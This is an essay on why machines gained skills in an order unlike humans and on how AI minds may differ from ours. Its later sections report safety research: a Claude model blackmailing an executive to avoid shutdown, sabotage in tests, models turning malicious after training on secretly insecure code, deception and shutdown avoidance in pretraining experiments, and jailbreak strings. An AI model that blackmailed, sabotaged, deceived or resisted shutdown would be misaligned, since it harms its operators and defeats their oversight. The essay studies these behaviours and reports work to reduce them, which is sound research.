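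If people can't say how they do something, programmers can't write instructions for a machine to do it. The economist David Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that we know more than we can tell. Moravec made much the same point in Hanson and Moravec (1998), where he wrote that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a giant mistake by trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought.

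On this account, hand-written programs should do badly at seeing, talking and walking, and machines should do better once they learn from examples or practice. That is roughly what happened. AlexNet, for instance, learned to distinguish leopards from cheetahs by training on labelled images, without hand-written rules for telling them apart.

Chess fits this explanation less obviously, because grandmasters can't fully explain where good moves come from, yet chess wasn't hard for hand-written programs. The rules allowed programmers to write a search that replaced the part of the skill they couldn't describe. A skill that people can't explain is therefore a serious obstacle only if there is no other way to get the same result.

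The account also doesn't explain why household work is still hard for robots. Robots have been learning from demonstrations for years, so no one has to put into words how to handle a wet towel, but they still handle towels badly. And Turing and Simon, at least, weren't misled by how easy movement feels.

### Fixed rules and open situations

If what matters is whether a task is closed, chess and spot-welding should come early, while household work and open conversation should come late. Whether a task is mental or physical shouldn't make much difference.

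Closed tasks are easier partly because a machine has to know so little about them. A program can store the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard in 32 bytes, and nothing else about the board matters. A kitchen can't be summarized this way. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec described a mobile robot as free to search the world, "looking for just the combination that will mess up your plan". In Digi.no's *Fem grunner til at det ikke finnes virkelig intelligente roboter*, the Oslo roboticist Kai Olav Ellefsen repeats a half-joking definition of an intelligent robot as one that can make coffee in a hundred different homes.

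This explanation fits running, where robots broke records on a level, cleared track long before they could cope with an ordinary house. Nvidia's director of robotics, Jim Fan, compares such robots to a blind gymnast. Hindustan Times describes the gymnast as performing a practised routine perfectly until a kerb or a small child gets in the way.

A photograph can show anything, but the organisers of the ImageNet contest made image recognition a closed task by using 1,000 fixed categories and one recorded label for each picture. Engineers did the same for walking when they wrote a scoring rule, and for conversation when they trained networks to predict the next token of a recorded text.

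A network that is good at predicting text turned out to be good at talking, which is an open task by any reasonable definition. Networks trained on closed versions of household jobs have carried over much less well to real homes, and this difference needs explaining. People may also be tempted to call a task closed only after a machine has done it, which would make the explanation impossible to disprove.

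Narayanan prefers this explanation and uses it to argue against the idea that reasoning is easy for machines. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec, such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks, worked only in tiny worlds with complete rules. Reasoning in law or scientific research needs common sense and knowledge of the world. In January 2026 Narayanan called this kind of reasoning "still very much unsolved".

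Mathematics and software are the obvious tests of whether the order was reversed. Machines now prove new theorems. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people who write tests for AI agents, warns that a task is now too easy if an average undergraduate could finish it in a few days. Its examples include writing a simple compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer) or even a simple operating system. It also mentions that an interactive text menu, which people find straightforward, can stop an agent completely.

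These results make it hard to argue that machine reasoning works only in toy worlds like chess. But mathematics and software are also the fields where a machine can most easily check its work, because another program can verify each step of a formal proof or run code against its tests. So the successes are consistent with Narayanan's suggestion that feedback sets the limit, even if they have pushed that limit much further than many people expected. The agents' trouble with half-hour office jobs in *OSWorld 2.0* is also consistent with it, although newer models have come out since that test.

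His objection is harder to judge for scientific research as a whole. A mathematician's job includes deciding which theorems are worth proving, as well as proving them. No program can check those decisions, and mathematicians themselves argue about them.

### Recordings and practice

Others think the order in which machines gain abilities depends mainly on data. On this view, machines should learn an ability early when many records of people using it already exist, or when machines can easily practise it.

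Conversation and image recognition fit this explanation well. The web supplied the text for chatbots and the photographs for ImageNet, which people then labelled by hand. Walking fits too, because simulation supplies years of practice in an afternoon. Chess fits in the case of AlphaZero, which learned from games it played against itself, but not in the case of Deep Blue, which won in 1997 with evaluation values that its designers had mostly set by hand. A fast enough computer may not need much data for a task with complete rules.

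The best-known estimate of the data shortage in robotics comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, by the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train current models. Reading the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama alone would take about 90,000 years at 250 words per minute, without sleep.

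A robot instead needs video together with a record of what its motors were doing. The largest collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of such data. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

Simulation can't fill the gap by itself, because it works for walking, and even for backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. A hand touches an object at changing points, both bend slightly, and friction depends on surface details too small to measure. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but nobody can yet work out exact finger movements from a flat image.

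The gap is real, but I wouldn't take 100,000 to one as a measure of it. A year of reading isn't equivalent to a year of folding towels, and most of what a chatbot has read is useless for any particular conversation. The one-year figure is also out of date. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data, or over 11 years' worth, in a single year. A fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock could record 100,000 years of data in ten years.

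Nobody knows how much data is enough, either. Ellefsen hopes that robots, like language models, will begin to cope with new situations once they have seen enough others, but he says it is uncertain when that would happen. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data from machines that sort parcels, and they still drop one a few times an hour. Goldberg's proposed solution, which is also his company's business, is to combine learning with traditional engineering so that robots can start work now and collect data on the job.

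### The price of a mistake

Ellefsen puts danger ahead of data as an explanation. He says the most obvious reason there are no intelligent robots around us is that the physical world is unpredictable and mistakes in it are dangerous. A heavy robot could fall on an old person or a child and kill them. Less seriously, a robot might break a glass every time it empties the dishwasher.

If the harm caused by mistakes explains the order, machines should enter everyday use first where mistakes do little harm and there is time to correct them. The dates when they did so closely match this. A weak chess computer loses a game. A chatbot's user can ask again, or at worst believes something false, whereas a walking robot that pauses to compute halfway through a step falls over.

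A big part of the difficulty is that robots can't always stop safely. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* points out that a self-driving car in trouble can usually pull over or brake, while a household robot that freezes might leave a pan on the stove or trip the person it was helping. An office agent can ask permission before it deletes a file, but a robot is always moving, so there may be no single movement for anyone to approve.

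Some robots deal with this by working very slowly. Punto Informatico's *I robot umanoidi fanno kung fu, ma non sanno aprire una porta* explains that a robot with little sense of touch can't feel that it is gripping too hard, but if it moves slowly enough it can see the error coming. Working that slowly is fine for tidying up overnight, but it is useless for catching a falling cup.

Mistakes do no damage in simulated training, but they are as harmful as ever once a robot is working in the real world. That may be why robots broke running records before anyone trusted them in a kitchen, where a fall is less acceptable than in a race. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the robot that won the 2026 half marathon hit a barricade near the end and fell, and people had to help it up. It still beat the human record.

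Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, found that factory customers routinely rejected robots that had worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, rolled over someone's foot or fell down the stairs. Customers would forgive one error after six months without any. A robot that does 100 small jobs a day would meet that standard if it failed about once in 18,000 jobs. The stair-climbing robots that succeed 93 percent of the time fail on 7 percent of attempts, which is more than a thousand times that rate.

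Image recognition gives a partial test, because engineers have used it both for tasks where errors do little harm and for tasks where they can kill. Software that sorted people's holiday photographs spread within a few years of AlexNet. Waymo's cars, which also have to recognise what they see, were being tested on public roads before AlexNet, yet driverless taxis took many more years to become an ordinary sight in a few American cities. Driving takes more than recognising objects, so the danger of mistakes can't explain the whole delay, though it probably explains a good part of it.

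What it can't explain is why chess machines reached the top before chatbots could hold a conversation. Mistakes are cheap in both.

### Who was trying

The simplest explanation is that machines got good at whatever researchers worked on. Narayanan says the paradox reflects which problems the AI community finds worthwhile. If so, the order in which machines master skills should change when funding and attention shift to other problems.

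Prestige played a part. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes a passage from *Mind Children* in which Moravec recalled that some creators of successful reasoning programs seemed to blame the poor results in robotics on the intellect of the people it attracted. Money was also short. Moravec wrote that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at around a million instructions per second from the 1960s until about 1990, while weapons laboratories kept buying faster ones. Even in 2000, only a few dozen small groups were working on robots that could navigate on their own.

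But effort can't explain why chess came before vision. A few graduate students built Deep Thought, and most of the money came later from IBM. Whole laboratories worked on vision for more than forty years after Papert's summer project and achieved much less. In his 1998 exchange with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if progress depends on computing power, we shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. AlexNet came close to that, with three people and two graphics cards, though they relied on decades of other people's research and on chips that video-game players had paid for.

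Walking best supports the explanation that the order depended on how much effort went into each skill. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, bought one of his first humanoids in the mid-2000s for about a million dollars, and an equivalent machine now costs around $50,000. The average price of humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72 percent between 2023 and 2025. Many more people can now afford to experiment, and racing robots cut their half-marathon time by more than two thirds in one year.

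Companies are now spending heavily on household work too, and much of the money goes to data. Hindustan Times describes a San Francisco startup called Asimov that sends a cleaner covered in sensors to a customer's home and charges nothing for the first three hours. A rival, Tau Robotics, charges $60 an hour and brings a humanoid robot to do the cleaning. If robots lagged mainly for lack of effort, they should learn to do laundry within a few years of learning to run.

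## What uneven abilities say about how machine minds differ from ours

A person who plays chess at grandmaster level can almost certainly also talk about the game and walk to the board. Deep Blue could do neither. A language model can talk about chess but has no body to walk with, and the network that controls a racing robot can't describe the race.

Many people argue that a machine's success at one human task is only weak evidence that it can do any other, because abilities that come together in people arrived decades apart in machines and by different methods. Some go further and conclude that machines with such an odd mix of abilities must also think differently from people and want different things.

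### Whether abilities come together in people

Almost everybody acquires the same basic abilities, including walking, talking, recognising faces and picking things up. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers have found positive correlations between nearly all tests of mental ability. The correlations are far from perfect, so plenty of people with a large vocabulary are bad at arithmetic.

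None of this shows that one ability depends on another. Someone who has never been able to walk can still be a brilliant talker. Brain injuries can also take away one ability and leave others intact. Aphasia is a loss of language, usually after a stroke. *Large Language Models* (2023), a review of the debate about these systems, mentions people with aphasia who can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what others are thinking.

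*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) used evidence about the human brain to distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. Functional competence is understanding and using language in the world, which also takes reasoning and general knowledge. "She dried the towel by putting it in the bath" is grammatical, but it makes no sense because a bath would make the towel wet. The human brain relies on different mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, and the paper judged language models surprisingly good at the formal kind but patchy at the functional kind. That judgement is out of date because models have improved enormously at reasoning since 2023, but the evidence about human brains doesn't depend on how well models perform.

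*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in an adult brain don't show that language and thought developed separately. A person who loses language at 60 has already used it for decades to learn about the world. So aphasia shows that people can reason without much language, but not that they would have learned to reason as well if they had never had any.

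Human abilities probably occur together mainly because people have similar genes, bodies and upbringings, and less because each ability requires the others. If so, there is little reason to expect the same combination in a machine that hasn't had a human life. A machine that can converse but not walk would be very puzzling only if conversation required the ability to walk.

### Whether they come apart in machines

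The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets one person against several machines. Different teams built Deep Blue, ChatGPT and Tiangong Ultra for different purposes, so the differences in what they can do don't show that any one of them, or the group as a whole, has a strange mind.

Testing one system on several tasks gives better evidence of uneven abilities than comparing different systems. Some chatbots, for example, could explain the rules of chess but then broke them, even though the same network was doing both.

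But language models' abilities are correlated to some extent. In 2024 the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, much as Spearman's schoolchildren had. This may be entirely because bigger models with more training text are usually better at most things that people write about.

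One human-level ability in a machine is stronger evidence of another when both come from the same training. A model that writes good French probably writes good Spanish too, since its training text contained plenty of both. Its French is almost no evidence that it could steer a robot's hand, which requires different training.

### From abilities to processes

People often conflate three conclusions about machines: their abilities are uneven, they reach the same results as people by different processes, and their motives and feelings need not be human. The evidence for the first is the strongest, because anyone can measure abilities without a theory of how the machine works.

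A machine's uneven abilities don't show that it works differently from a human mind. Someone with aphasia also has very uneven abilities, but has a human brain. Researchers have to study the underlying processes directly to compare them. They have done so in chess, where Deep Blue's method was plainly different from a grandmaster's.

Language models are harder to study because engineers trained them rather than writing out the steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about the dangers of AI, argue in *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, from If Anyone Builds It, that AI already does its work very differently from people. They add that the difference is harder to see when a machine uses its intelligence to imitate humans.

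Researchers can sometimes see how a model works behind its imitation of people. In 2025 a team at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5. When the team asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to add one way and to describe adding another way, which is a reason to be careful with anything a chatbot reports about itself.

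Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and philosophy in London, describes a difference in timing between language models and people. He notes in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) that a computer can pause a language model between two tokens for any length of time without affecting its answer. Nobody can pause a child who is catching a ball, because the ball keeps moving, and a person's brain stays active even during sleep.

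How different two processes seem also depends on how closely one looks. A chip and a brain have very little in common physically, but a chess player and the small network trained on Othello moves both keep track of a board. Something inside a language model may therefore resemble something in a person, despite the physical differences.

### From processes to motives

We can't infer a machine's goals from its uneven abilities or unusual processes. Two equally strong chess players may have different goals, one wanting fame and the other a quiet income. Different processes can also serve the same goal. For example, a thermostat and a person who puts logs on the fire can both keep a house warm.

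Deep Blue shows that a machine can do what an ambitious person does without having ambition. In the essay on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it had no passion for chess, and that people can be sure of this because they understood its program in detail. A promising young player who suddenly lost all ambition and enjoyment would play much worse, but Deep Blue needed neither because its method of finding moves didn't use them.

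That shows that a machine's motives need not be human, but not that any particular chatbot's motives aren't. Anyone making the stronger claim has to explain where human motives come from and why the chatbot's training wouldn't produce something similar.

Fear probably evolved because frightened animals ran away and survived, and resentment may have helped our ancestors deal with people who cheated them. A chess program such as Deep Blue did not evolve under these pressures, which easily explains why it lacks both motives. The case of a language model is much harder, because its training rewarded it for predicting what frightened and resentful people write. Predicting them well may require the network to build some working model of fear and resentment. That would still leave open whether the network has these motives or only represents other people's.

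### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman gave this discussion its best-known phrase, "the space of possible minds", in the title of a 1984 paper. Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds* that Sloman thought it obvious that there is more than one kind of mind. Sloman wanted researchers to think about minds more systematically, using what they had learned from people, animals and computers. He later suggested studying possible designs for minds together with the requirements each design has to meet, and he expected to find trade-offs rather than a single right design.

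*The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes the animals on this planet, any extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people could build. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) equates minds with software and then proves that there are infinitely many of them. The proof depends on that premise, and it doesn't show which minds engineers are likely to build.

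In his 2025 paper, Shanahan charts the space of possible minds on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick goes in the bottom left corner, low on both. He puts nothing in the region for beings that are highly conscious but not at all like us. He argues that if nobody can find a way to interact with a thing and get to know it, we have no use for the word "conscious" in describing it, however complicated its behaviour. He admits that the chart is philosophically dubious and that he uses it only to make a point.

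Shanahan puts chatbots at the edge of that empty region. They use language as people do, but in other respects he finds them stranger than bees or octopuses, which have bodies and share our biological history. He is describing language-model chatbots of early 2024 that had no tools and no memory between conversations. An agent that works on a computer for days or controls a robot might therefore belong somewhere else.

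The idea of a vast space of possible minds helps counter the assumption that every mind must be like ours. It is much less useful for predicting what a given machine will be like, because engineers don't pick minds from that space at random. Most possible books are gibberish, but a reader in a bookshop has no reason to expect gibberish. Similarly, training a network on human writing may produce a mind from a small and fairly human part of the space.

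Yudkowsky and Soares reject two common ways of thinking about AI, anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism. Their example of anthropomorphism is a story in which an AI turns on humanity because people made it work hard without pay, which assumes without further argument that the AI would have humanlike emotions. They also reject the mechanomorphic story in which an AI carries on with its task until everyone is dead, without ever realising that people would have objected. A machine good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what people had meant.

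Yudkowsky and Soares reject both stories as arguments, even though both end in the kind of disaster they expect. They think an advanced AI would probably be indifferent to people and might kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else. That claim also needs further argument, which they try to supply with an account of how training shapes goals. The uneven abilities of machines play little part in that account.

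The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think comparing AI to a humanlike intelligence is misleading. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes their complaint that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They find it more useful to ask what people will do with AI, and how quickly institutions can adapt to it, than what sort of creature it is.

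Comparing AI to electricity is a good correction to a lot of talk about what "the AI" wants. The comparison is less helpful once a company gives a chatbot access to its email and lets it work unsupervised, because someone then has to predict what the chatbot will do if it finds a compromising message. Imagining what a person would do sometimes works surprisingly well.

### Characters learned from human writing

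Language models make some of the same mistakes as people. For example, many people accept this argument: all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because things that aren't flowers need water too. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models' answers about such arguments, like people's, depended partly on whether the conclusion was believable. A stereotypical logical machine would have assessed only the form of the argument.

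*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for much of this likeness. To predict a story about a woman who asks a rival for a job reference, a network needs some model of what each of them knows and wants. Training on billions of pages teaches it to simulate a huge number of such characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think it is reasonable to attribute human traits to the assistant, as readers do to a character in a novel, but risky to attribute them to the underlying network.

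This explains some odd behaviour. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Another, explaining why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Training a model to say it wears a blazer would be pointless, so the models presumably took these details from human characters.

Experiments on how training on one task affects behavior in others provide stronger evidence. In 2025 researchers trained language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then began to express a wish to harm people. Learning a narrow skill would not explain this, but it makes sense if the training also changed what kind of character the network was simulating, because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious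 in general.

The persona account also predicts that training a model on the same insecure code should do less damage if the user asks for it, since a decent person might write insecure code for a security class. When other researchers added such requests to the training data, the models no longer became generally malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully on stage.

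Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's plain summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that training a model to act like a humanlike character may lead it to develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. Emulating emotions does not necessarily mean having them. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about those in biological brains.

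### Whether stories about AI shape AI

If a chatbot draws on characters in its training text, it may also draw on fictional machines. Beguš told Nautilus she shares the worry that models have learned from HAL and the Terminator how an AI is supposed to act.

Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model completed the sentence with making paperclips. A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and nothing in Claude's training would have rewarded an interest in paperclips. The test doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the prompt practically called for one, but it suggests that the model drew on that writing to invent a motive for an AI.

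In a fictional scenario with higher stakes, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account from the same company, that the model treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually go. To check this, they changed the AI's name in a similar test, where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under a name other than Claude, but it still misbehaved quite often as Claude, so the name was only part of the explanation.

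They then trained models on new stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them about blackmail. Fourteen million tokens of these stories, a tiny amount for a language model, clearly reduced misbehaviour. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

Leistner (2026) reported the work for Euronews under the headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, which is stronger than the evidence. Good stories might reduce blackmail even if bad stories didn't cause it, just as aspirin cures headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues also blame a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and rarely showed the model using tools such as email.

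Another remedy was more efficient than stories. Training on only three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a *user* about an ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour to about the same level as training on 85 million tokens of examples much closer to the test. A person who thinks carefully about other people's dilemmas may well behave better in their own, so this too looks rather human. Anthropic was testing its own product with its own methods, so other laboratories would have to repeat the work before anyone could rely on the exact figures.

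The only way to find out how the original training text affected a model is to change the text and train again from the start. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed, including material about evil fictional machines such as HAL. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about one percent of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well.

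The team then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One was the kind people fear from AI, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose that action. The artificial documents covered scenarios like those in the middle column but not those in the last.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
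|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI clearly affects what it expects an AI to do. But the evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Choosing the bad action 51 percent of the time is no sign of a consistent preference for it, since guessing would give 50 percent, and the added bad examples made no difference in the other scenarios. After further training in conversation and safety, the model that had read them misbehaved less than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of behaviour it has already learned to recognise.

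The filter removed news reports and safety research as well as fiction, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to HAL. The models were small, and each version was trained only once because every run was expensive. Choosing between two written options is also very different from running a company's email.

### Mistakes no person would make

Other behaviour doesn't fit the idea of AI as an electronic human. Language models that are good at advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and some have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself and apologised. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, which would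 not work on a person.

Marks and colleagues reply that the network is still portraying a humanlike assistant but isn't always able to do it well. Similarly, a novelist may have a character say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know better. This explanation is plausible for mistakes about the letters in "strawberry", because a model receives text as tokens, not separate letters.

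The reply also makes the persona account hard to disprove, because human behaviour counts in its favour and inhuman behaviour is treated as a fault in the performance. To test the account properly, researchers would have to predict which mistakes will look human.

A different kind of gap showed up on ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games that come without instructions. A player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on both how many games a player solves and how many moves it needs compared with people.

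When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, the leading language models scored under 1 percent on them. Models of that generation could already write software and solve difficult mathematics problems, so their abilities were extremely uneven.

Newer models have come out since, so that score doesn't show what current ones can do. A better score wouldn't show that a model plays as people do, just as Deep Blue's victory didn't show that it thought like Kasparov. An uneven profile of abilities describes one system at one time, and claims about how that system works inside need other evidence.

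Models might even become less humanlike as they improve. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, whether or not a human character would do it. *The persona selection model*, by Marks and colleagues, leaves open what happens as companies use more reinforcement learning. One reader discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong called this an especially important question.

### A chatbot says it is resentful

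Suppose a chatbot that has answered a company's customer complaints for months tells an employee that it resents doing this work without pay or thanks.

Someone who reads a resentful message from a chatbot as they would read one from a colleague infers that the chatbot remembers how people have treated it, that its resentment has been building up, and that it probably still feels resentful when it is doing something else. They also infer that it may do careless work or take revenge when nobody is watching, and that an apology might help.

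Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a mere machine infers that the message is empty. On this view, the program has no feelings, it has only put together words that often occur together, and those words have no connection with what it will do next. The employee can therefore ignore the message, as they would if a printer displayed it.

Both readings go well beyond the evidence. Many chatbots start every conversation afresh, so this one can't look back on months of complaints unless the company stores notes for it. But unlike a printer, it can decide how to answer a customer. A chatbot that writes like a resentful employee may go on to act like one, because it tends to continue in the character it has adopted.

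Marks and colleagues argue that if the network portrays an assistant that believes people have mistreated it, it may also portray that assistant as vengeful, and sabotage could follow whether or not anything involved is conscious. This resembles the story that Yudkowsky and Soares reject as anthropomorphism, but it adds the further argument they ask for by giving a reason why training on human writing might produce humanlike resentment.

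Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) recalls a related proposal he made earlier with two colleagues, that people can use human terms for a chatbot fairly safely if they treat its behaviour as role play. A chatbot playing a role can still do damage if it has access to, for example, customer records.

The employee could start by checking the rest of the conversation. If they had just asked whether the chatbot felt exploited, that question may have prompted the complaint. Asking neutrally in a hundred new conversations would show how often the chatbot complains without prompting. If it also agrees that it loves the job whenever someone suggests it, neither answer is much evidence of how it feels.

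The company could learn more from the chatbot's work than from what it says. It could give identical tasks to copies that had complained and copies that hadn't, include a harmless opportunity to sabotage some of the tasks, and compare the results. It should also delete the complaint from some of the conversations before the tasks begin. If the bad work then stops, the complaint was keeping the chatbot in character, but if it continues, something more lasting is probably responsible.

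Researchers with access to the network could look for the pattern of activity that represents resentment in stories about people. The same pattern might also be active when the chatbot is only reading an angry customer's letter, so they would have to weaken it and see whether the complaints and the sabotage became rarer. To find out whether the chatbot had learned its grievance from fiction, they could also train a second model without stories of mistreated robots, as Tice and colleagues did with writing about AI in general.

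If all these tests agreed, they would show whether the resentment was stable, where it came from and what it made the chatbot do. They would not settle whether the chatbot felt anything, because researchers disagree about what evidence could. A company could still use the results about its behaviour to decide whether to leave it handling customer complaints overnight.
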